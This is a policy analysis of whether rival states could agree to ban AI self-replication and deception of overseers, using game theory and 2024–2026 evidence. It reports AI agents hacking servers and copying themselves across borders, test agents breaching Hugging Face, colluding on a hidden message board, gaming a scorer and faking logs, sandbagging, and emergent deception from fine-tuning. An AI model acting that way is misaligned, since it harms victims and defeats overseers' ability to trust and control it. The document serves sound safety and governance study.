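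A smaller change in S also helps. If the payoff for refraining alone is 0.5, the trust required falls to one third. Jervis considers the fear of exploitation the main source of insecurity between states. A starving hunter will take the rabbit even if he trusts his friends, but a well-fed one can wait. Similarly, a state that could survive the other's cheating does not have to react to the first ambiguous sign of it. For this reason, some American analysts around 1960 thought both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union better protected its missiles from attack.

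A worse shared disaster favours restraint in some games but not in others. In the original table, lowering P from 1 to 0.5 reduces the trust required to one third. But in the prisoner's dilemma, with T at 5, lowering P to −1 produces the game of chicken. A state facing a risk-taker now does better to back down, but a state facing a careful rival still does better to exploit it. A government that is visibly terrified of the disaster may therefore be easier to coerce. Each state has a reason to convince the other that it will never back down, and Jervis mentions several ways to do so, including binding oneself in advance and pretending not to understand the situation.

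All of this assumes that governments care about their own payoffs. Stein also considers governments that care only about the gap between themselves and their rival. In the original table, such a government counts running the risk alone as a gain of 3, refraining alone as a loss of 3, and both governments making the same choice as 0. It will run the risk whatever the other does, even though both would be better off in absolute terms if neither did. Two pairs of governments can therefore face different games over the same technology, depending on which of these they care about.

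### Shared rules, reassurance and policing

Stein first set out his theory of what agreements require in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), which his book reprints almost unchanged. He distinguishes dilemmas of common interests from dilemmas of common aversions.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard dilemma of common interests. Both sides want mutual restraint, but each would abandon it for a quick gain. They need what Stein calls collaboration, an agreement that defines cheating and provides enough monitoring for each side to spot it immediately. He cites the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear arms, and the International Coffee Agreement, whose members divided the market among themselves and needed extensive enforcement provisions to prevent cheating.

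In a dilemma of common aversions, the parties want to avoid a particular outcome and have more than one acceptable way of doing so. Two drivers who reach a crossing at the same moment both want to avoid a collision, though each would like to go first. They need only coordination, such as a rule that the car on the right has priority. They may disagree about which rule to adopt, because a rule that Cadillacs always go before Volkswagens would also prevent collisions but would favor Cadillac drivers. Once they have a rule, it needs no policing, because anyone who ignores it risks wrecking their own car.

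Stein calls such rules self-enforcing, by which he means that a breach itself immediately harms whoever commits it, without anybody retaliating. The economist L. G. Telser used the term more loosely, to include agreements that people keep because breaking them would leave them worse off later. Under Telser's definition, an agreement may be self-enforcing even though each side would cheat if it expected no response.

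Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, restated and extended many of Stein's points. He thought scholars were wrong to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the one basic problem of cooperation, because coordination problems behave very differently. A government that treats every problem as a prisoner's dilemma will therefore demand inspectors where a shared convention would be enough. Mistaking a prisoner's dilemma for a coordination problem is more dangerous, because a convention does not stop a party that profits from cheating.

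In an assurance game, both sides agree on the best outcome and neither gains by cheating on a partner that complies, so it is neither of Stein's dilemmas. The two sides mainly need reassurance. Inspection can provide some of it even though nobody is tempted to cheat, because, as Jervis explains, it relieves immediate worries and warns of later dangers. He also recommends breaking a large commitment into a series of small ones, so that each side can check whether the other kept the last promise before risking more on the next.

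The harder problem for a government with the original payoffs is telling whether its rival shares them or is an exploiter with a T of 5, since either kind of rival would promise to refrain. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, studies costly signals, which expose the sender to a real loss. His central result is that trustworthy governments can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

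The example shows why this might be so. The exploiter loses one point by refraining, whatever the other state does. The trustworthy government loses a point by refraining only if the other state runs the risk, and otherwise gains one. A government that means it therefore gives up less by taking a first step of restraint. But the exploiter also has more to gain from winning the other's trust (5 points against 4), so the step must demand a large enough sacrifice that bluffing isn't worthwhile.

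Offensive realists think states must assume the worst about one another's intentions, so they expect conflict even between states that mean no harm. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and note that there is little empirical work on how such states build trust.

Penalties can turn a prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game. If running the risk alone is worth 5, a penalty of 4 with an even chance of detection reduces its expected value to 3, as in the original table. The two states still need to trust each other, because refraining makes sense for each only if it expects the other to refrain with a probability of at least one half. Penalties may also do harm where temptation was already low. Scott and Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* reports some evidence from private contracts that coercive sanctions displace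 the parties' own motives for keeping their word. It explores whether the same could happen between states, but evidence about contracts is only weak support for that.

Fearon, in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, objects to sorting problems by game. He argues that in most negotiations the parties first bargain over which agreement to have, a coordination problem, and then have to enforce it, a prisoner's dilemma. This is a good reason not to give a whole treaty a single label. His claim that enforcement always has the same structure is less convincing, because once drivers have settled who has priority, none of them gains by causing a crash.

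### Where the 1972 agreement belongs

Some of the rules in the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the collision regulations and the signal code, solved coordination problems and were self-enforcing in Stein's strict sense. Captains needed to know who would give way and what each signal meant, and a captain who ignored either endangered his own ship.

The bans on mock attacks and other harassment are harder to classify. Crews that steered at each other to see who would turn first were literally playing chicken. Harassment also had some advantages, since it gave spy ships a closer look and could disrupt the other side's exercises. According to Stein, rivals can resolve a game of chicken either by agreeing who gives way or by both settling for their second choice, mutual restraint. He says mutual restraint does not enforce itself, because each side still gains by exploiting the other's restraint.

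The bans would still have been self-enforcing if both navies had valued calm seas more than the gains from harassment, as in the original table. Events after 1972 fit this fairly well, since each navy changed some of its practices after the other complained. In an assurance game, a complaint can be enough to restore mutual restraint because both sides want to return to it.

But the same behaviour also fits a prisoner's dilemma that the two navies expected to play repeatedly. Suppose running the risk alone has a payoff of 5 and one breach ends cooperation for good. A state that cheats gains one point now and loses three in every later round. Cheating then leaves it no better off as long as it values each round at least a quarter as much as the one before. Jervis accepts that an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma resembles the stag hunt in this respect. The agreement would then be self-enforcing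 only in Telser's sense, with the loss of future cooperation acting as a mild threat.

Stein doubts that repetition can do this in international politics, because states can disappear and the stakes are usually so high that states act on their fear of being exploited. His doubts apply less at sea, where a bumped hull did not endanger either country's survival and the two fleets expected to meet again soon. The record does not show which game the admirals thought they were playing, so the evidence that shared fear of accidents was enough is stronger for the coordination rules than for the bans on harassment.

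The negotiators also made the agreement easier to keep by leaving out fixed distances and limits on spying, so neither side had to give up much that it valued. A stricter text might have given both navies a reason to cheat.

### The payoffs for AI

To apply the table to AI, let "refrain" mean that a state keeps its developers from building systems that copy themselves without approval or deceive their overseers. A danger to every state does not necessarily give each state a reason to refrain. If a rival's system escapes and does damage abroad, a state that refrained may suffer as much as one that did not. Such damage lowers S and P by the same amount, so it gives a state a strong reason to want its rival to refrain but no reason to refrain itself.

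A state's choice depends on how much extra danger its own systems create and what it would gain by accepting that danger. If the danger outweighs the gain even when the rival is careless, each state should refrain whatever the other does. If the danger outweighs the gain only when the rival is also careful, the states are in an assurance game and need reassurance. If the gain is always larger, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a single irreversible accident could end the game before anyone could retaliate. Which of these cases applies to an AI system that copies itself, and does the same one apply to a system that deceives the people in charge of it?

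## Who is harmed when an AI system copies itself or deceives its operators

A government has a self-interested reason to prohibit autonomous replication and deception of overseers only if its own AI systems would harm its country. Copies can run on anyone's computers, so the country that built the original may suffer only part of the harm. A system that deceives its operators harms them first, because they act on its output.

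### How copies would do harm

A language model normally cannot read or copy its own weights, the file of numbers that makes it work. But *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that people can turn a model into an agent by letting software carry out the commands the model writes. An agent with access to the weights could copy them.

The owner of the machine a copy runs on loses computing power and perhaps data. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists the dangers as uncontrolled spread, excessive use of resources and disruption of critical services.

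Where the copies end up depends on which machines the agent can break into and which are powerful enough to run it. Capable models need servers with suitable graphics processors, which only a small fraction of servers on the internet have. Most of these servers are presumably in countries with large AI industries. If a system escaped from an American or Chinese laboratory, many of its copies would therefore probably run in the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most.

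### What tests of replication have found

In 2024 OpenAI and Google tested their own models on parts of the replication process and reported that the risk was low. Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai then tested the whole process in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They told two AI systems to replicate themselves on the computer the systems were already using and gave each ten attempts. An attempt succeeded if it produced a separate working copy that did not depend on the original. The system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded five times and the one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 nine times. Neither ever refused. In one failed attempt, the system shut down its own model by mistake.

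The title overstates the result. A person had ordered the copying, and the systems did not have to break into anything. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 systems, and 11 of them copied themselves. The smallest of those 11 had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. The researchers mainly used open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. A commercial system that runs only on its developer's servers would first have to steal its own weights, because otherwise the developer could turn off the original and the copy together.

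*RepliBench*, a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, breaks replication into skills such as obtaining weights, buying computing power and keeping access to it. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later tracked progress on 11 of the 20 tasks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models had passed 60% by summer 2025.

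These were simplified tasks in controlled settings. In the real world, a system would have to complete the whole sequence undetected. The models were weakest at the last steps, installing themselves on new machines and staying there. UK AISI judged the models unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory.

That judgement is about a year old, and a test from May 2026 combined more of the steps. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a Palisade Research study, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a server, find its login details and install a working model there. The table excludes attempts in which the agent refused.

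| Model | Release | Working copies / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 / 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 / 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 / 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 / 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 / 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 16 / 48 (33%) |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of a Qwen model instead, and their scores measure the skills needed for replication.

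In a separate trial, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland then reached a fourth machine in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human help. The researchers had chosen the route, so the trial doesn't show where an escaped system would go, but it does show that copies can cross borders faster than most organisations would notice them. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of ten days for intrusions into companies.

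The targets were easy because each had one known type of flaw and none of the defences a company would normally install, and the agents did not have to find a server to attack. The researchers think finding powerful, vulnerable machines on the open internet would be the main obstacle for a real system.

A model that can copy itself may not try to. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously, but researchers have provoked attempts in staged situations. In a 2024 experiment that Air and colleagues describe, Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials after training on documents about a plan to retrain it to obey harmful requests, compared with 0.5% of trials without those documents.

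### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented accident so far involved hacking rather than replication. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that runs a widely used site for sharing AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and had put the agents in environments that were supposed to have no direct internet access.

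According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble had begun two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in training received a task that required files it could not reach. It tried to get online by attacking an internal store of software packages, but failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded and were using the store to leave one another messages. On 26 June agents took administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and investigators traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

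The agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had failed to act on several warnings.

By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI later brought in two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

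Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents were looking for a general way to cheat the automated scorer, and they hoped that data held by Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login details exposed online and shared them with the other agents. By the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. Within another 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 parts of the production system and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

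Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July, nine days after they first ran commands at Hugging Face. It then stopped the test, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal research model that had done most of the damage.

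Wijk and colleagues read the agents' recorded reasoning and found that the agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected it to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help other agents. Earlier, in July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the models may not even have considered their behaviour cheating.

### The first victims

Hugging Face lost private code, data and credentials. The agents had launched part of the attack from an application that belonged to a customer of another company, Modal. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model also took control of some of OpenAI's cloud servers, after using keys left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access. OpenAI had to rebuild the servers, but says its customers' data was unaffected.

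The developer and other American firms therefore bore most of the known harm, which supports the premise that a country's own AI systems can endanger it. But the damage could easily have spread abroad, because developers around the world, including Alibaba, distribute their models through Hugging Face. Some of Palisade's agents downloaded Alibaba's weights there.

Anthropic had an accident similar to OpenAI's. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations. The breaches dated back to April and happened during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. The models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

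OpenAI calls its incident "an outlier scenario" caused by impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages from other agents. It also found that models can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the setup ChatGPT users get than in the test. That is reassuring about its public products, but laboratories test their most capable models before release, often with safeguards off. Anthropic's disclosure also makes it harder to believe that such accidents require a very rare combination of events.

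Neither company's accident was a case of autonomous replication or lasting loss of control. The models behind OpenAI's agents were running on the company's own machines, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the test once it knew what was happening. If the models had installed themselves elsewhere during the nine days before OpenAI knew, ending the test would not have been enough to stop them.

### When a system deceives the people in charge

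Governments and developers decide whether to rely on an AI system based partly on tests and partly on what the system reports about its own work. Suppose a model hides a dangerous ability during testing, and a government approves it to help run the electricity grid. If the model later misuses that ability and causes a blackout, the country that approved it is harmed. That country's rivals, which don't use the system, may even benefit.

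An AI system that deceives its operators can also harm rival governments, though less directly. A government that believes false reports from its own system may repeat them to others in good faith. It might assure a rival that an escaped system was under control because its monitoring software showed that it was, and both governments would then stop looking for copies. Deception therefore also threatens the exchange of warnings that a mutual safety agreement depends on.

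Evidence of deception was thin in 2025. UK AISI confirmed that models could deliberately underperform on tests when told to (sandbagging). It then searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for unprompted sandbagging and found none, although in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. The search covered models' written reasoning, so it could have missed a model that did not write down its intention.

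The Hugging Face incident is stronger evidence that models will try to deceive without being told to. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained faked entries. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI also found attempts to hide cheating from the scorer.

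The agents were almost always trying to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found no agent whose stated reason for tampering was to fool humans, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. A successful fake would also have made the model look better at hacking than it was, whereas regulators have more to fear from a model that looks less capable than it is. But people learn what a model can do largely through automated scoring, so an agent that reliably fooled the scorer would also mislead its developers.

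The investigation also depended on AI. There was too much material for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They caught it making errors and often accepting the agents' account uncritically. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. A government investigating a larger accident would probably face the same difficulty and have less time.

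Another case from 2026 concerns obedience more than honesty. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a September report that OpenAI had dropped the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A developer that cannot trust a product to follow instructions has a commercial reason to hold it back, even if no foreign government threatens it. The decision is only modest evidence about states, because a company can lose its customers over one bad release, and OpenAI had already attacked another firm by accident.

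### How evenly the harm falls

The kind of agreement two rival states need depends partly on how much of the harm from a risky AI system falls on the state that allowed it. Suppose each state can let its developers build such a system. A state that does so gains 7 points, but the system causes 10 points of expected damage, split equally between the two states. If both refrain, both get 0.

A state that runs the risk alone gets 7 − 5 = 2, which is better than refraining. If both run the risk, each also suffers 5 points of damage from the other's system and gets 7 − 5 − 5 = −3. A state that refrains while the other runs the risk gets −5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though the harm is shared equally.

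Now suppose that 9 of the 10 points fall at home. A state that runs the risk then loses 2 points more than it gains, whatever its rival does, so it should refrain even without an agreement. Deception of overseers is probably closer to this case, while replication is probably closer to the equal split. But a government has to suspect deception before it can count the harm, and a successfully deceived government may believe that it is running no risk.

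The choice is an assurance game only if a state gains less from running the risk when its rival refrains. That would be true if the state took the risk mainly to avoid falling behind, but it does not follow from shared harm alone.

The accidents of 2026 suggest that a large share of the harm from an American system can fall on the United States itself. They are much weaker evidence about China, because both developers were American. Many of an escaped Chinese system's targets might also be American companies, in which case the United States would be harmed by accidents on both sides. Harm could also be unequal because some countries rely more heavily on networked computers or can disconnect their systems faster.

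The severity of the harm is more uncertain. The known damage was stolen data, compromised servers and lost work, and the companies contained it within weeks. A government could reasonably accept accidents of that size in order to lead in AI. The argument for restraint is much stronger if similar accidents could become catastrophic, and experts disagree about how likely that is.

Those who are worried cite how quickly the abilities have improved and how long OpenAI took to notice. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. Air and colleagues add that developers are training agents to pursue longer tasks, and that an agent with a long task does better if nobody shuts it down.

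There is also evidence for the sceptical case. The agents at Hugging Face pursued a better test score so single-mindedly that some crashed their own runs to gather information for the others, which systems determined to survive would be unlikely to do. Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate, and the most capable models would still have to steal their own weights and find expensive hardware to run on.

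Better tests might narrow the disagreement, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists assessing the risk of loss of control among its research problems. Until researchers make progress, two governments could study the same accidents and reach opposite conclusions about the danger their own laboratories pose to them.

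## What states give up by forgoing autonomous replication and deceptive AI

A government may expect its own AI systems to harm it and still build them because they are useful. A mutual safety agreement therefore also depends on states losing little military or intelligence capability when they give up autonomous replication and deception of overseers. Whether they would lose little depends on the agreement's wording. States would give up much less under a ban on unapproved self-copying than under a ban on every system able to copy itself, and the published proposals differ on which ban to adopt.

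### What the prohibitions cover

Five AI behaviours are easy to confuse, and governments value them very differently. An AI system might copy itself without anyone's approval, or spread through an enemy's networks on its government's orders. It might keep working on a mission after losing contact with its commanders. It might deceive the people in charge of it, or deceive an enemy on their behalf.

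The proposals all prohibit unapproved copying, but they differ on whether a state may order a system to spread. The Beijing statement requires human "approval and assistance", so a cyberweapon that could spread between machines unaided would break the rule even if a general had approved the operation. The Global Call for AI Red Lines requires only authorization, so the same weapon would comply as long as it could not spread without an order. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* says that a system must respect prohibitions on behaviour "even if explicitly instructed" otherwise. But it defines self-replication as copying without human approval, so a system that spreads on its government's orders would not meet the definition.

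None of the three mentions agents that have lost contact with their commanders. The Global Call's example about termination might still cover them, because nobody can immediately stop an underwater drone that receives no radio signals.

The Beijing deception clause protects only a system's "designers or regulators", so it doesn't prohibit deceiving an enemy. However, foreign inspectors could be both regulators and adversaries, so a government that trained its military AI to look weak during an inspection would arguably break the rule. Following the rule would mean giving up a real capability, but a state that objected to losing it probably wasn't planning to keep the agreement.

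### What a commander would lose

An AI model copying itself without approval has almost no military value, because a government that wants another copy can approve one. An unapproved copy takes computing power from other work and may expose an operation. It may also leak the model, since whoever owns the machine it lands on can keep the weights. A state that guards its models against foreign spies therefore already has a reason to stop the models from copying themselves.

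Spreading on a state's orders is more useful to the state, because self-spreading code can reach machines that are not connected to the internet. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, got into an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant and damaged its centrifuges. It also infected many thousands of computers elsewhere, which helped expose the operation.

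The NotPetya malware harmed companies in the country accused of releasing it. In June 2017, according to the American and British governments, the Russian military hid destructive code in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The code spread to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk, the American drug maker Merck, and two Russian companies, the state oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz. A White House estimate put the total damage at about $10 billion.

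NotPetya may still have been useful to Russia, even though it damaged two Russian companies that no Russian commander would have chosen as targets. Ukraine suffered far more, and Rosneft said that it had switched to a backup system and kept producing oil. The harm to Russian companies evidently did not persuade the military intelligence unit behind NotPetya to give up destructive code. American prosecutors later charged officers of the unit with attacking the computers of the Winter Olympics in February 2018, less than eight months after NotPetya.

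An AI system might be a more discriminating weapon than NotPetya, because it could work out whose computer it was on and spare friendly ones. It might also find routes its makers had not foreseen. However, a state seldom needs to put the model itself on the target's computers. During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the models stayed on OpenAI's own machines while their agents ran commands on the victim's servers. A state could do the same to any target it can reach over the internet. Copying the model onto the target's network would help mainly if that network were isolated, and few isolated networks have the graphics processors that a capable model needs. A state that gave up self-replicating AI would therefore probably lose little for now, though it would lose more if capable models became small enough to run on ordinary computers.

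Commanders have even less use for AI that deceives its overseers. They decide where to send people and weapons partly based on what their systems report, so a false report can get their own troops killed. A military may well want an AI system to keep secrets from some users, but the system can do that by declining to answer.

### What defence ministries want

Defence ministries want machines that can work without constant contact. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced a programme called Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Despite the name, the machines do not copy themselves. In the war in Ukraine, jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish its flight alone is more likely to reach its target. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) claims that both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands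 within two years, despite international talks on limiting such weapons. The paper is preliminary and was written by one author with AI assistance, so its numbers need some caution, but the growth itself is not in doubt.

Militaries also want to be able to stop their machines. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and calls for clear procedures for turning a system's functions on and off. An AI system that spread until its operators could no longer recall it, or that lied to them, would fail both requirements.

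A dispute in early 2026 shows that governments do resist limits on what their officials can do with AI. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Department of War barred officials from using the company's AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to lift these limits, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Nobody reported that the department wanted models that copied themselves or misled its staff.

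A military would lose a great deal by giving up agents that can work out of contact with their operators. Requiring every system to respond immediately to a stop signal would prohibit many of these agents. Negotiators could avoid most of this loss by also accepting systems that shut themselves down after a set time or outside a set area. This would weaken the rule, because a shutdown timer is useless if the system has learned to reset it.

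### Banning the ability or banning the act

The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line for AI systems. Under this wording, a system breaks the rule by copying itself. The Beijing statement and the Global Call instead prohibit systems that are *able* to copy themselves, which could require states to give up far more.

An agent that can replicate by breaking into machines, installing software there and avoiding removal can also attack an enemy's networks, search its own side's networks for weaknesses and run a data centre. In Palisade Research's tests, models with no access to their own weights still broke into servers and installed a different model there. Nobody knows how to remove a model's ability to replicate without damaging its other hacking and programming skills. A state that gave up the ability would therefore lose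 tools that its companies sell and its intelligence services want.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the broadest objection to any limit. They argue that AI adds so much to a state's power that governments will undermine any rules that really restrict it, and that China would cheat while American law forced the United States to comply. This is a serious argument against banning AI that is able to replicate autonomously, because a side that cheated would keep its best hacking agents while the other lost them. It is much weaker against banning the act of autonomous replication, because China would gain nothing by secretly letting its own systems escape from its laboratories.

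A less demanding reading of the word "able" considers where a system runs as well as its skills. A model on a locked server, with no access to its weights and no way to send large files out, cannot copy itself however good it is at hacking. Under this reading, a state could comply by controlling access, limiting outgoing traffic and isolating its most dangerous tests. These precautions cost money and slow researchers down, but a prudent laboratory needs most of them anyway to stop thieves.

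This reading does not work for open-weight models, because anybody can download one and give it access to its own files. All the models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests were open-weight ones from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the rule covered the ability to self-copy, developers would have to stop publishing their more capable models. American companies such as Meta publish weights too, but the rule would probably hurt China more, because its leading developers rely on open release to win users abroad.

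The ability to deceive is even harder to separate from general competence. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, cite an experiment in which the most advanced language models of the time could understand and induce false beliefs in others, while earlier models could not. They infer that every future model above some threshold will have this ability, whether or not anyone trains for it. A few generations of models are limited evidence for such a broad claim. But if it is true, a state that gave up AI able to deceive would have to give up capable AI as well.

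The Beijing clause avoids the worst of this problem because it covers only systems that can *consistently* mislead their designers or regulators. Whether a system can do that depends partly on how well those people can detect deception. A state could therefore comply by improving its monitoring, without giving up the model's general skills.

If the standard of proof is high, even the narrow prohibitions could require states to give up a lot. The article on the OECD's site would have developers demonstrate before release, with high confidence, that a system will never cross a red line. It says of the developers of many current language models that "probably they cannot" do so, and it would have them redesign their systems. Under that standard, a state that renounced only a useless behaviour could lose its most useful systems because nobody can prove that they will never engage in it. Governments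 that want to give up less would have to accept weaker evidence and more risk.

### Whether a model can deceive only the enemy

A state could renounce AI that deceives its overseers and keep every tool for deceiving its adversaries, assuming engineers can train a model to lie to one group of people without making it more likely to lie to another. There is some reason to doubt this assumption from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning (extra training) on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones.

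The best-known experiment is by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and gave the user no warning. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. In reply to a complaint about a husband, for example, the fine-tuned model suggested hiring a hitman. It was also more willing to deceive.

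The 20% figure probably overstates the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers chose the eight questions for their interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. But when they repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with six larger sets of questions, the model again became worse on all of them. The largest increase, 23 percentage points, was in deception.

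A small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 also became more deceptive after Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on severely wrong medical advice, as they report in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. It deceived in 34% of tests, up from 27% before fine-tuning, while fine-tuning on correct advice lowered the rate to 22%. Fine-tuning on severely insecure code left the rate unchanged, but subtly insecure code raised it to 32%.

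In most of these experiments the model learned to harm its user, and none trained a model to deceive an enemy on the user's behalf. Betley and colleagues found no similar effect when the user in the training examples had openly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. They suggest that a model learns from the apparent intent behind its answers as well as from their content. A defence ministry would ask for deception openly, so this result suggests that its training may avoid the effect.

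A later study by the same research group makes the result look less reassuring. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the earlier examples in which the user asked for insecure code. The model then behaved well on ordinary questions but misbehaved when a question resembled the training material, for example by mentioning an educational purpose.

They also trained models to tell obvious lies under an instruction that presented lying as acceptable. This prevented misbehaviour on standard tests, but instructions with a similar form could bring it back, including some with the opposite meaning. Letting the model learn from its own outputs, or from written reasoning, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

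Mixing in good examples can also hide the effect. When a fifth of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave almost no harmful answers to standard questions. But when it was asked to format its answers like computer code, 22% of them were harmful.

If a military trains a model to deceive an enemy, the model might also lie to an officer reviewing a deception operation, because the officer's questions would closely resemble the ones on which it learned to deceive. It might do so even after passing every test that did not mention the operation. This prediction extrapolates from small experiments, and nobody has published a test of it.

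Researchers disagree about how general the problem is. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of twelve open models. In five of seven affected training runs, they could avoid it by stopping early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the task. Betley and colleagues had concluded from a different model that early stopping was not a simple fix. The newer study covers many more models, but its results are less reassuring for a military than its title suggests. Both affected models had over 200 billion parameters, and a military that wanted a skilled deceiver would presumably choose a large model. One of the two, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, still misbehaved under hostile prompts after its training was stopped early.

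Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a more optimistic explanation. They could largely predict how badly a model would behave on a question from how close the question was to the training data, as measured inside the original model. They also found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one model to another. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes earlier work which concluded instead that models trained on different bad examples converge on a shared representation of misalignment, because general bad behaviour is easier to learn than narrow bad behaviour.

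If Li and colleagues are right, a ministry could identify the risky questions in advance, but they would include an officer's questions about the deception operation. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) say in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the cause "remains open" and that existing remedies reduce the effect without removing it. Their tests on eight models also show that two models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour can misbehave in very different ways, so a government that wanted to know whether its model had become deceptive would have to measure deception separately.

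Deception may be difficult to remove once a model has learned it. Starace and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to behave deceptively in response to a particular trigger. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one method taught the models to hide it better.

An AI model may not need special training to deceive a state's enemies. In *Four Bridges* (2026), an experiment with a multi-player game, every frontier model tested deceived other players without being instructed to. The average rate was 73%, and rates for individual models ranged from 6% to 100%. An intelligence service could probably get useful deception from an ordinary model by describing the situation and the goal, so it would have less reason to risk training a model specifically to deceive. The result is also a concern for the people who supervise such models, since the researchers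 speculate that models may deceive wherever they face similar incentives.

A ban on deceiving overseers would probably leave a state with most of its ability to deceive adversaries. The state might have to avoid some kinds of training, keep its deceptive models away from other work, and test them with questions that resemble their missions. Much of this is in its own interest.

Schreiber and Goldstein also worry that a defence ministry could fine-tune a model to refuse fewer orders and unintentionally get one that deceives and sabotages. Their example is hypothetical, and Betley and colleagues found evidence against it. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned in the same way.

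### The clause on self-improvement

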